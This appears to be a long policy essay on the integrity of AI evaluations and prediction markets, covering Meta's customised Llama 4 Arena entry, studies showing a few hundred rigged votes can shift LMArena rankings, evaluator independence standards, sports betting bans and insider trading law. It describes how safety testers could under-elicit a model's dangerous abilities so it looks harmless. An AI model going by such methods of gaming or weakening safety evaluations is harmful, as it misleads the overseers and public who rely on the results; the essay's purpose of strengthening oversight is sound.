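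The same policy lets a company ask for a public model's rating one day before it appears on the leaderboard. A company can have harmless reasons for asking, such as preparing an announcement, but for that day some of its staff have the information a trader would want.

### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised a strong result on Arena for an entry named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". The entry ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users who downloaded the public version of Maverick soon noticed that it lacked the chatty, emoji-filled style of the model on the leaderboard.

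The two were different models. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the public version to the leaderboard. It said Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The public version did much worse. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it finished below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and quotes a social media post that put it in 32nd place.

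According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had labelled this one as experimental. The company told The Verge that it experimented with many versions. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained its models on test questions. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time. In January 2026, after he had decided to leave, he told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

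LMArena's policy of May 2025 restricts the public leaderboard to models that are generally available as a download, through a paid API or in a public app. Meta's experimental entry would not have qualified. The rule deals well with this problem because anyone can test the public version and compare. In Meta's case, users caught the difference within days, without inside information or a formal investigation.

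That kind of discovery is less likely with a safety evaluation. A lab may test one version for dangerous abilities and then continue training before release. Few outsiders have the means to repeat a biological weapons test on the final model, and the public would see no obvious difference, such as missing emojis, between the two versions.

### Rigged votes

Arena's users also grade the models, and hiding the models' names is meant to stop them from voting for a favourite. Two studies from January 2025 tested how well the ranking would hold up against people who identified the models anyway.

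*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and several universities, found that about a thousand votes were enough to promote a chosen model or push down its competitors in an offline copy of Arena without bot protection or similar defences. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and improved a model's rank with only hundreds of new ones. The most efficient method also used votes between other models, which can change the chosen model's position because Arena's formula estimates all the ratings together.

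Neither study interfered with the live site or provides evidence that anyone has rigged it. The vote counts involved are small compared with normal voting, though. LMArena lists a new model after roughly 3,000 votes, so a few hundred dishonest ones would be a substantial share. A lab with thousands of employees or a trader with a large position in the monthly contract could produce that many in an afternoon.

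The operator worked with the Google study's researchers on stronger defences. Its 2025 policy lists bot protection, a check on each vote, a daily limit for each internet address, and a delay before new rankings appear so that staff can deal with problems. The operator also planned statistical checks and optional user accounts. These measures make an attack harder, but they mainly target automated voting and would probably not stop a few hundred employees who each voted a few times from home.

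Anyone can recalculate LMArena's ranking from the published votes to check that it is correct. But LMArena promised to release the votes and the models' identities, not the voters' identities, so only its own staff could see that a suspicious group of votes came from one office. Those staff could also rig the votes themselves or overlook rigging by others.

Sports leagues appoint their referees and forbid them to bet, but an Arena grader can be anyone with a web browser, including someone who holds a contract on the result.

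### Match fixing and the employer's interest

A compromised grader is much like a bribed referee. Both decide a result without taking part in the contest, and a second official can check their decisions against a record, which for an AI test is the model's saved answers. Regrading may be easier than reviewing a match, because the new grader can work without knowing which lab made the model or what score it received before.

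A tester who wants a dangerous model to look harmless only has to put less effort into eliciting its abilities, just as a player who wants to lose can miss a shot he would normally make. Porter's short games stood out because the league and the bookmakers could compare them with his averages. A new model has no record of its own, but testers can compare it with its predecessor. A sudden fall in a dangerous ability would be suspicious, but a rise that is smaller than it should have been would look normal.

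Meta's Arena entry was more like a team fielding a stronger player under a teammate's name. Athletics allows something similar to choosing the best of 27 scores, since sprinters can qualify for a championship with their fastest time of the season. People accept this because the rule is public and applies to everyone. On Arena in early 2025, many competitors did not know they could make extra attempts, and readers did not know that some competitors had made them.

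The main difference between sport and AI testing is who gains. Fixing usually hurts the player's own team. The Raptors were paying Porter to play, and his early exits made them worse, so his employer and his league both had reasons to stop him. A flattering benchmark score, by contrast, helps a lab sell its model, and a low score for a dangerous ability helps it launch on time. An employee who produces either score may be doing what a manager hoped for, perhaps without being explicitly told to.

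Teams don't usually benefit from losing on purpose, but there are exceptions in sport, such as the badminton pairs of 2012, whose own teams stood to benefit from the losses. AI labs usually stand to benefit from altered evaluation results too, but no federation oversees them.

Labs have some interest in accurate results. Their leaders need to know what a model can do before millions of people use it, and false safety statements may expose a company to legal liability. A lab would also want to catch an employee who made its model look worse to win a bet. Relying on the lab alone to police tampering is a problem mainly when the altered result makes the model look better, because the manager who would have to report the tampering may have a launch date that depends on that result. Complete logs are of little use in that case if only that manager can read them.

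### What standards for independent evaluators require

Outside testers are the obvious remedy, if the lab does not control them too. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organisations that the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs, published a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent and includes a checklist for testers to fill in.

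SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has described how it applies the main conditions. The tester must have enough access to do the job and must report where access fell short. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the write-up. A lab may cover the cost of a test, but payment may not depend on the result. The lab sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but it has no right to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. SecureBio tells readers whether any deletions materially affect its conclusions.

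AEF-1 relies heavily on disclosure to address conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes its central clauses and finds several gaps. The checklist includes a question about whether any of the testers "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". A tester who left the lab last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months.

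Bak-Coleman cites METR's disclosures about its 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which show that one evaluator was discussing a job with the company during the work. The answer to the checklist question on simultaneous employment was still "No", so that question alone would not have revealed the talks. METR did tell readers about them, so readers could take them into account. There is no evidence that the talks influenced the findings.

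Another clause requires that the lab under test did not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". It doesn't mention control by a competitor, which might want the lab to get a bad result. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, an AI research company that OpenAI named in November 2026 as one of its outside assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

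His criticism is strongest on past employment and job offers, where other professions have ordinary rules that the forum could copy. A complete ban on former lab staff would be harder to justify because few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of them learned at a lab. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators because repeated work with the same lab may make them too sympathetic to it. A new team, however, needs time to learn how the lab's systems work.

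The AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in September 2026, after the heads of several labs called for "embedded" evaluators, outside testers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed the forum's letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories say that labs should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who assess similar risks, and they should be able to speak directly to the company's board. Labs should not be able to punish them for unwelcome findings, and their funding should be secure enough to survive such findings. Labs could still request deletions, but only for a limited time and for specific reasons such as security or intellectual property.

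This standard is voluntary, and deletions are already a problem. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on extensive access to the company's private data. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, saying that the material could help other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose the deletions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's reason may well be sound, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on that evidence, and no second team can check it without the same access.

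A lab can also refuse a tester access next time. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe them risk losing access or facing legal threats. A tester who depends on a lab's goodwill therefore has a reason to soften a report even if the fee is fixed. According to a reader's comment on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a footnote in the report acknowledges that the companies could leave the exercise without any public notice and that METR avoided some unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. METR stands by its conclusions and has called for clearer rules on what companies must disclose.

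The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argues that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by testers they have selected. That overlooks tests by government institutes, though these often depend on the companies' agreement too. In professional sport, the league assigns the referees, and a team cannot replace one it dislikes. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which companies would pay into a fund for evaluations but would not choose the evaluators.

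## Who is barred from betting, and on what

Complete logs and independent testers make a result harder to alter, but they don't stop insiders from betting on it. A betting ban has to specify which people and which bets it covers. Sports bodies have worked on both questions for about a century, and AI labs could borrow much of their wording.

### Baseball's two penalties

Baseball's club owners approved harsh penalties for betting and game-fixing in January 1927. According to Pomrenke's *No Duty to Perform*, they acted after it came out that two star players, Ty Cobb and Tris Speaker, had tried to fix a game between their teams.

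The current version is Rule 21, which Major League Baseball (2021) requires every clubhouse to display in English and Spanish. It applies to players, umpires, and all officials and employees of the clubs and the league. Any of them who bets "any sum whatsoever" on a baseball game is ineligible for one year if he has no duty in that game, and permanently if he has one. A separate clause permanently excludes anyone who deliberately loses a game or fails to give his best efforts to win it, even if nobody bet on it.

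Major League Baseball used both betting penalties on 4 June 2024. It permanently banned Tucupita Marcano, an infielder who had placed 387 baseball bets through a legal bookmaker (Major League Baseball, 2024). He had staked $87,319 on major league games, and 25 of his bets included games of the Pittsburgh Pirates, his club at the time. He missed all of those games with a season-ending knee injury, and the league found no sign that anyone had manipulated them. Marcano was the first active player in a century to receive a lifetime ban for gambling, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *MLB suspends Phillies minor leaguer José Rodríguez for one year* (2024).

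The league suspended four other players for a year each. While in the minor leagues, each had bet on games of the major league club affiliated with his own team. The lighter penalty applied because they had no part in those games. Together they bet about $1,700 on major league games. One of them, Michael Kelly, came out $28.30 ahead on the ten bets that led to his suspension.

The two penalties depend on a person's role in the game, not on what he knows about it. A minor league pitcher may hear that the parent club's best hitter has a sore wrist, but he can't affect the game. Marcano couldn't much affect his club's games while he was injured, but the league counted his membership of the club as a role in them. An AI lab could draw a similar line between employees who worked on a result and colleagues who only heard about it.

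### Tennis, football and the Olympic sports

Tennis's betting ban covers more people than baseball's. *Tennis Anti-Corruption Program* (2026), the rulebook of the International Tennis Integrity Agency (ITIA), bars everyone it covers from betting on any aspect of any tennis competition. It covers players, tournament staff, coaches, doctors, agents, family members, business associates and tournament guests. It leaves out contractors who cook, clean or do maintenance, along with others who have little to do with players or matches and no access to non-public information about players.

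A player who stops competing without formally retiring remains covered for two years after their last tournament. The programme also bars covered people from working for a tennis betting company and from delaying or manipulating the entry of scores. Its definition of a bet includes any financial speculation on an unpredictable event, which is broad enough to cover event contracts. The definition excludes prediction games with no money at stake.

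The Football Association (FA), which governs English football, bans more kinds of bet. Under its rules for 2026–27, players, staff and officials in the upper levels of the game may not bet on football anywhere in the world. The ban includes bets on transfers, the hiring of managers, team selection and disciplinary matters. The people it covers also may not "instruct, permit, cause or enable" anyone else to place such a bet. LawInSport's *Betting On Inside Information In Football* examines how the FA used this wording against two England players, Kieran Trippier and Daniel Sturridge, in cases about betting by other people.

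Before 2014, the FA's betting ban depended on which competitions a person's club played in. An FA official quoted in MyJoyOnline's *English FA global betting ban comes into effect* said the old rule was perhaps "a little bit open to interpretation". The FA's general secretary, Alex Horne, told the BBC in *Football betting* that the new message could not be simpler: a player cannot bet on football at all.

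A narrower ban still applies in the lower levels of the English game. A part-time player there may not bet on competitions he has played in that season, or on matters that concern any club in his league, but he may bet on most other football. The FA treats every employee of a club as taking part in all its matches, so it doesn't have to show that an accountant, for example, had any influence on a match. The Irish FA, which runs football in Northern Ireland, also limits its ban to a person's own league or competition.

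The International Olympic Committee (IOC) sets a minimum standard for all Olympic sports in its *Olympic Movement Code on the Prevention of the Manipulation of Competitions* (2022), which forbids participants to bet on their own sport or on any event at a multi-sport competition where they are accredited. Under the IOC's *Guidelines for Sports Organisations on Implementation of the OM Code PMC* (2025), "sport" is broad enough that a diver may not bet on swimming, because one international federation governs both. The guidelines also suggest that federations could exempt recreational athletes, as Norway does, so long as the athletes don't bet on their own competitions or hold inside information.

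### Why the bettor's knowledge doesn't matter

Like the NBA's rule, these general bans apply whether or not the bettor has secret information. The IOC explains that betting on one's own sport can create a conflict of interest, because insiders could take advantage of what they know. A ban deals with that conflict without anyone having to find out whether a particular bettor used inside knowledge. The Olympic code also prohibits these bets regardless of whether they win, whether the bettor is competing, or whether they affect anyone's performance.

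In the 2024 baseball cases, all five players denied having inside information, and the league didn't need to disprove this. It would probably have failed to do so in Marcano's case. He was receiving treatment at the Pirates' stadium and could easily have heard which teammates were unfit, but he won only 4.3 percent of his bets on major league games, which doesn't suggest that he knew much.

The source's knowledge does matter when someone passes on information and another person bets. In tennis, giving an unpaid tip is an offence only if the source knew, or reasonably should have known, that someone might use it for betting, and someone then appears to have done so. The FA is stricter. Once a bettor has used the information, the source has to show that he did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that it was for betting. In its guidelines, the IOC warns that a rule on disclosure can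 cover almost any remark about an athlete's fitness, and it advises disciplinary bodies not to punish anyone in doubtful cases.

The tennis wording would suit AI labs better than the FA's. Researchers discuss their work at conferences and with friends at other labs, and many of these conversations are useful. A researcher who mentions that a training run went well shouldn't have to prove her innocence because a stranger overheard her and placed a bet.

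There are reasons to forbid insiders to bet on their own side, even though they already want it to win. A baseball manager with money on tonight's game may use a tired pitcher whom he should rest for tomorrow. If he bets on his team most nights, his bookmaker can infer that he expects to lose when he doesn't bet. Losing bets can also leave him in debt to people who want favours. Jontay Porter said he joined the NBA scheme because of such debts.

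The same problem could arise at an AI lab. Suppose a manager owns contracts that pay if his company launches a model by 31 December. He and his employer both want the launch to succeed. But if a safety evaluation needs another week, which would delay the launch until 3 January, he has a personal reason to cut it short.

### Whom an AI ban should cover

A draft rule for AI labs could follow the FA's treatment of club employees and count everyone who works at a lab as an insider for all its models. A ban limited to the evaluation team would be too narrow, because many other employees may have access to the results, as with the search data in the Spagnuolo case.

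| Group | Who would be covered | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lab staff | All employees and directors | Results and launch dates spread beyond the team responsible |
| Contractors | Those with access to unreleased models, results or launch plans | Cooks and cleaners stay outside the ban, as in tennis |
| Outside evaluators | Everyone who works on an assessment or can see its results | They can influence a result as much as the lab's own testers |
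| Benchmark authors | Permanent staff in full, and one-time question writers for that benchmark only | A question writer may know the answers but not how a model scored |
| Leaderboard operators | All staff | They see the votes early and publish the ranking that settles the contracts |
| Government testers | Everyone with access to results | They may see unpublished results from several competing labs |
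| Close family | Members of the household and financial dependants | An insider could otherwise bet through a spouse |

Sports bodies can apply their betting rules to all these groups through registration and accreditation. A tennis player's guest needs a pass to enter the players' area, and the organisers can make the pass conditional on following the rules. AI has no single accreditation system that covers everyone. A lab would have to write the ban into its employment contracts and its agreements with contractors and outside evaluators. Benchmark makers, leaderboard operators and governments would each have to adopt their own version. If one of them didn't, its staff could bet without breaking a betting ban like this.

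Family members are harder still to cover, because a lab has no contract with an employee's husband. The lab could adopt the FA's wording, under which the employee breaks the rule if she permits or enables his bet. This leaves a gap for bets she knew nothing about, but punishing her for those would be unfair.

The ban also has to last for some time after a person leaves. Two years, as in tennis, seems long for a field where labs replace their models every few months. One year would probably outlast most of the launch plans and test results a departing employee knows about. A shorter period would be reasonable for a contractor who saw only one model, if the lab has since released it.

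Members of the public who vote on Arena can also influence a result, and no staff list would include them. In March 2026 Polymarket barred users from betting if they are in a position to influence the outcome, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026). Read literally, this rule would cover anyone who votes on Arena while holding a leaderboard contract. But one vote has almost no effect, and Polymarket doesn't know who voted. A ban on organised voting by contract holders would be easier to defend than a ban on betting by all voters.

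### Narrow and broad bans on bets

The narrowest option is to forbid insiders to bet on their own organisation. It's easy to explain and interferes little with their private lives. But it works badly for rankings, where an insider's bet against a competitor can be as good as a bet on their own organisation.

A Google employee who knows that an unreleased Gemini model is about to reach first place could bet against the models listed on Kalshi. If traders give the current favourite, a Claude model, a 60 percent chance, she can bet against it for about 40 cents a contract and make 60 cents if it loses. But the contract is about a model made by Anthropic, so a ban on bets about Google might not cover it. A ban limited to bets about one's own employer makes even less sense for outside evaluators, because the bets that matter for them are about the labs they test.

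The broadest option is to forbid insiders to bet on anything related to AI. The FA does this for football, and it had good reasons to prefer a simple rule. But it is harder to tell whether a contract is about AI than whether it is about football. Contracts on the unemployment rate, a chipmaker's revenue or the next election may all depend partly on AI. Most lab employees know no more about these subjects than other well-informed people, so banning them from such contracts would do little for the markets' integrity. It would also deprive the markets of forecasts from people who understand the technology.

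A list of banned contracts would be more practical. It would cover any contract whose outcome depends on a model, launch, test result, safety decision or senior appointment at a named AI developer, and any contract settled by a named benchmark or leaderboard. An employee could check the list before betting, and nobody would need to ask what she knew. She could still bet on elections or film awards, just as baseball players, according to Sports Illustrated, may place legal bets on other sports.

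The list would need regular updates, and some bets would always fall outside it. A lab's lobbyist might know that a senator is about to drop an AI bill, and a contract on the bill might not be on it. A general ban on using confidential information would cover that case, but the lab would have to prove what the lobbyist knew. The FA's handbook also has both kinds of rule, a ban on betting on football and a separate ban on using non-public football information for betting.

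The ban on using confidential information should also apply to play-money sites such as Manifold, where the 2023 leak took place. A complete ban on play-money forecasting would be excessive, because a researcher who predicts a benchmark score for fun has little reason to alter it.

Penalties could differ as they do under Rule 21, with the heavier one for people who bet on a result that they or their team helped produce and the lighter one for everyone else on the list. A recruiter who bets $20 on a competitor's launch date has committed a minor offense, but a tester who bets on a score from her own evaluation has given everyone a reason to doubt the score, even if she ran the test honestly.

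### What companies forbid now

Semafor asked more than 100 businesses, including law firms and banks, about prediction markets in early 2026, and few had explicit rules. Several large companies have since adopted them. Some forbid employees only from using confidential information to bet, while others forbid certain bets even if the employee has no such information.

| Company | What staff may not do | Type of rule |
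|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use confidential OpenAI information for personal gain, including on prediction markets | Ban on using secrets |
| Apple | Enter event contracts that involve confidential information from their work | Ban on using secrets |
| Emcor (construction) | Make prediction-market trades that involve non-public information | Ban on using secrets |
| Seagate (data storage) | Speculate on matters "where Seagate is the subject" | Ban on betting |
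| Smith & Wesson (firearms) | Hold any event contract connected to the company | Ban on betting |
| Goldman Sachs (banking) | Trade on certain prediction markets | Ban on betting |

The wording of OpenAI's rule comes from the message about the employee it dismissed, which Gizmodo quotes from Wired. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* (2026) describes the Emcor, Seagate and Smith & Wesson policies and calls Smith & Wesson's the strictest. The Goldman Sachs ban dates from July 2026. That month, *Goldman leads wave of prediction market bans at financial firms* (Cohen, 2026) reported that hedge funds and investment advisers were considering their own policies.

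Apple's policy, filed with its annual report on 3 November 2026, is the most detailed of those that target secrets. Mullan (2026), in *Apple Bans Staff Using Secrets On Prediction Markets*, explains that it applies to directors, employees, contractors and consultants, as well as relatives who live with them or depend on them financially. It covers confidential information about other companies, including suppliers and customers, and forbids staff to pass such information to people who might trade on it. Penalties can include dismissal and repayment of share awards. The previous version, filed in 2024, did not mention prediction markets.

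An AI lab could use much of this text. Apple's wording would cover an employee who learned from a chip supplier that a competitor had delayed a model. The sentence quoted from OpenAI's policy would not cover that employee on its own, because it refers only to OpenAI's own information. Apple's wording also includes contractors and consultants, so it could cover outside testers who worked for a lab on contract.

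Google did not comment to Semafor. The Anthropic measure that drew press attention in 2026 concerned how employees sell their shares. Intelligize pointed out that such a measure would not stop an employee from trading Kalshi contracts on the timing of a model release.

The OpenAI and Apple rules are therefore weaker than the sports bans, because the company has to connect the bet to a secret. That may be easier for a technology company than for a sports league, because company systems often record who opened which file, and investigators can compare those records with the dates of the bets, as in the Spagnuolo case. But an employee who hears a launch date over lunch leaves no such record, and a rule like Smith & Wesson's would still apply to him.

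Intelligize also reports that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to bar employees from betting on outcomes tied to the employer and to make staff in sensitive roles disclose their prediction-market accounts. Following this advice would bring a lab closer to the FA's model, but the ban would still not cover a Google employee who bets against a Claude model.

### Shares as a stake in the result

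Labs forbid some bets on their success, but they pay their staff in shares, which rise in value when the company does well. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that its closing price that day valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. One percent of that is $17.5 billion, nearly 500 times the amount traded on Polymarket's monthly leaderboard contract in its busiest month.

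The $17.5 billion belongs to all the shareholders together, so one employee's stake in one test result is much smaller. It can be estimated as

expected gain = value of shares × effect on the share price × change in probability.

Suppose a tester owns $5 million in shares, an on-time launch would raise the price by 2 percent, and a lenient safety evaluation would make an on-time launch 10 percentage points more likely. Her expected gain from leniency is

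$5,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 = $10,000.

These figures are invented for comparison. If she bets on the launch date instead, raising the chance by 10 points adds 10 cents to the value of each contract. To gain the same $10,000, she would need 100,000 contracts, which would cost $30,000 at 30 cents each. In this example, a $30,000 bet gives her as much reason to be lenient as $5 million in shares, because the bet depends on a single event while the share price depends on thousands.

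A betting ban is therefore still worth having at a company that pays its staff in shares. But few AI contracts are large enough for a $30,000 position, and only a few employees are likely to try one. Shares give almost everyone at the company the same financial interest, including the managers who review the tester's work. In the example, the expected gain for all of Anthropic's shareholders together would be 0.2 percent of $1.75 trillion, or $3.5 billion.

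Shares also give their owners some reason to be honest. If a lab releases a dangerous model after a weak evaluation and someone is harmed, the share price may collapse. An employee who still holds her shares would lose money, whereas an event contract on the launch date would already have paid out. This incentive depends on how long employees must keep their shares and on whether anyone would trace the harm to the evaluation.

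Sports rules allow people to profit from winning. The Olympic code excludes official prize money, appearance fees and sponsorship payments from its definition of an improper benefit. A striker who gets a bonus for each goal has a reason to play better, and the match is supposed to measure how well he plays. An engineer who improves a model because she owns shares in the lab is in the same position. A colleague who owns the same shares and grades the model's safety is more like a referee who owns part of one of the clubs.

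Sports rules are less helpful on ownership itself. The Olympic code counts shareholders of a company that organises competitions as officials and forbids them to bet, but it doesn't stop them from owning the shares. The FA has even let some club owners bet on football, under an unpublished policy that the London barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2023) criticised.

### What the usual remedies leave unsolved

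Companies already have ways to stop employees from trading company shares on inside information. One is a selling plan, known in the United States as a 10b5-1 plan, in which employees schedule their sales in advance. These plans are typically for senior executives and some finance and legal staff. Reuters reported in July 2026, citing The Information, that Anthropic was considering them for all its employees.

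A preset trading plan works well to stop employees from trading on a result, but does much less to stop them from altering one. An employee who sees a bad safety score on Monday can't sell on Tuesday unless she had already scheduled the sale. But she may be able to influence a score that comes out before a scheduled sale. If her plan will sell $1 million in shares on 1 March, and a flattering score in February raises the price by 2 percent, she receives an extra $20,000.

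Spreading out the sales would help. If the plan sells the same shares in 50 equal weekly parts, a rise that lasts only one week is worth $400 to her. A lasting rise would increase what she earns from all her later sales, so she would still benefit from results that make the company look permanently better.

Another remedy is a closed period, during which staff may not trade. Public companies often let most employees sell shares only in windows after they publish their quarterly results. A lab could also bar trading from when its testers see the first scores for a new model until it publishes them. But large labs test models almost continuously, so the closed periods might overlap so much that staff could hardly ever sell. Staff would also keep their shares during a closed period, so they would still gain from a good result.

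Barring safety testers from owning shares would solve more of the problem. A lab could pay its testers in cash and require them to sell any shares they already own. The ban would have to include competitors' shares, because a tester who owns part of Google has a reason to be harsh on Anthropic. It could exempt broad index funds, in which any one lab is a small part of the total. The main drawback is that if colleagues receive shares that may double in value, a lab would have to offer its testers a lot of cash or accept that many good ones will prefer other jobs.

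The rule is easier to adopt for outside evaluators, and it would fit well with the conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 letter. But it would not cover someone who hopes to own shares soon, such as the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic. A waiting period of perhaps a year between testing a lab and joining it would deal with this, though it would make evaluation work less attractive to people who want to work at a lab later.

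Executives are the hardest case because they decide where the safety threshold lies, whether a model has crossed it and when to launch, and they often own far more shares than any tester. Investors want them to have a large stake in the company, so a rule against it is unlikely. Even if testers own no shares, a manager who does can ask them to reinterpret a score. Limits on the manager's trading would not prevent that, but a threshold fixed in advance and an outside evaluator with the right to publish would make it harder to hide.

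## What the law already forbids

Few labs have a betting ban as broad as the FA's, so the main limits on AI insiders come from general law. In the United States, someone who uses an employer's secrets to place a bet may go to prison. The law on altering a test result has far more gaps. Several countries have made it a crime to fix a football match, but the main AI laws contain no equivalent offence for fixing an evaluation, and their penalties apply to companies.

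### The four elements of misappropriation

Misappropriation is trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to the person or company it came from. Section 6(c)(1) of the US Commodity Exchange Act forbids deceptive conduct in connection with futures, commodity sales and swaps. Swaps are a broad class of financial contract that, in the CFTC's view, includes event contracts. The CFTC put the section into effect in 2011 with Regulation 180.1, which it modelled on the main US rule against securities fraud. Before a 2010 reform, the CFTC could act on the misuse of confidential information only against its own staff and employees of exchanges and similar bodies, according to Jacobs, McKay and Salley (2026), in *Any Bets on Who Will Regulate Prediction Markets?*

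Suppose an outside evaluator in California is testing a lab's next model, and Kalshi has a contract on whether the lab will release it this month. On Monday she learns that the model's safeguards have failed and that the lab will postpone the launch. That evening, the day before her team's report comes out, she buys 5,000 contracts against the launch at 40 cents each. She spends $2,000 and later collects $5,000.

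| Element | What the CFTC has to show | The evaluator's case |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | The facts were not public and would have mattered to other traders | Nobody outside the lab and her team knew of the failure or the delay |
| A duty | She already owed confidentiality under a law, a rule, an agreement or an understanding | She had signed a confidentiality agreement with the lab |
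| A breach | She used the information for herself without the lab's knowledge | She told nobody about the bet |
| A trade | She traded intentionally or recklessly in a contract that the Act covers | She bought on purpose, but courts disagree about which event contracts the Act covers |

She would probably be liable, but she might not be if the facts were slightly different. If she had overheard two strangers on a train discussing the delay, she would have owed nobody a duty. If she had signed nothing, the CFTC would have to show that her duty came from something else, perhaps an informal understanding with the lab. A clear confidentiality clause in every evaluator's contract would therefore make these cases easier to prove.

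The offence is deceiving the source of the information, and it doesn't matter that the people on the other side of the trade knew less. Stock market law is stricter with company executives, who owe a duty to the shareholders they trade with. Commodity markets developed partly so that businesses could protect themselves against price changes by trading on what they knew. The CFTC brought its first insider trading case under the regulation in December 2015, against Arya Motazedi, a gasoline trader who traded oil and gas futures for himself ahead of his employer's orders. As Jacobs and colleagues point out, he could legally have used the same information to trade for his company.

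### The Martoma case

The closest precedent is a stock market case involving a safety test. Sidney Gilman, a neurologist at the University of Michigan, chaired the committee that monitored safety in a trial of bapineuzumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Elan and Wyeth were developing. Mathew Martoma, a portfolio manager at a unit of the hedge fund SAC Capital, consulted him through a firm that connects investors with experts, at a rate of about $1,000 an hour.

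In July 2008, Gilman gave Martoma the trial's disappointing results shortly before presenting them at a conference. SAC sold its shares in both companies and bet that their prices would fall. Prosecutors put the profits and avoided losses at about $275 million. A jury convicted Martoma in February 2014, and he received a nine-year prison sentence.

Gilman was in much the same position as an outside AI evaluator. He worked for neither the hedge fund nor the market, owed confidentiality to the companies whose product he was assessing, and knew the result first. He avoided prosecution by cooperating and testified against Martoma. The case concerned only trading, since nobody accused Gilman of altering the results.

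The case also shows what US law requires when one person leaks and another trades. In stock cases, prosecutors must show that the source broke a duty for some personal benefit and that the trader knew it. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that a gift of information to a relative or friend who trades on it can meet the benefit requirement. Martoma argued on appeal that he and Gilman were not close friends. The appeals court upheld his conviction in 2018, relying on the evidence that Gilman was paid for his advice.

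How this applies to event contracts is less clear. The CFTC used Regulation 180.1 in two cases of leaked information in 2020, and the leakers were paid in both. In one, the energy trader Marcus Schultz passed his employer's secrets to a broker, who shared the profits with him. In the other, employees of the oil trader Vitol bribed agents of state-owned companies in Brazil, Ecuador and Mexico for information. An evaluator who tells a friend about a delayed launch and gets nothing in return would be harder to prosecute. Prosecutors could call the tip a gift if she meant him to bet, but they would probably have no case against her if she was merely indiscreet.

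### The CFTC's warnings in 2026

On 25 February 2026, just after Kalshi announced penalties against two traders, the CFTC's enforcement division published an advisory on prediction markets. Kalshi had given the MrBeast video editor a $20,000 fine and a two-year ban, and a candidate for governor of California who had bet on himself a $2,200 fine and a five-year ban. The CFTC pointed out that it could also have acted, since it "has full authority to police illegal trading practices" on these markets.

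The advisory collected existing law. Morrison Foerster's *Prediction Markets and the Law of Insider Trading* lists the practices the advisory named, including misappropriation, prearranged trades, wash sales (in which a trader is effectively on both sides), and fraud and manipulation in general.

David Miller, a former securities fraud prosecutor, became the CFTC's enforcement director in March. NYU Law reports that in his first speech in the job, on 31 March, he emphasised that prediction markets were not exempt from scrutiny for insider trading. The agency brought its first insider trading case over a prediction market in April, against Gannon Van Dyke, the soldier who bet on Maduro's fall.

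Debevoise concluded from the Spagnuolo charges that the government's theory covers ordinary corporate secrets as well as state secrets. The firm advises companies to define confidential information to include product launches and platform rankings, which are the subjects of most AI contracts.

### Whether event contracts are swaps

Regulation 180.1 may not apply to an event contract that isn't a swap. The Act defines a swap partly as a contract whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Almost any event could fit that description, but a federal judge in Nevada objected in October 2025 that such a broad reading would bring nearly all sports betting under the CFTC.

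Appeals courts have since disagreed about whether Kalshi's sports contracts are swaps. In April 2026 the Third Circuit held, two to one in a preliminary ruling, that they are (ElHachem 2026, *States Cannot Regulate Prediction Markets on Federally Registered Exchanges*). In August the Ninth Circuit found that Kalshi was unlikely to show this (Proskauer, *Hedge or Bet*). In September New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter (ABC News 2026, *Why is New Jersey taking the legal battle over prediction markets*), and by November three appeals courts had divided on it (Vladeck 2026, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*). These cases are about whether states can apply their gambling laws to Kalshi, but a narrow definition of a swap would also narrow the insider trading rule.

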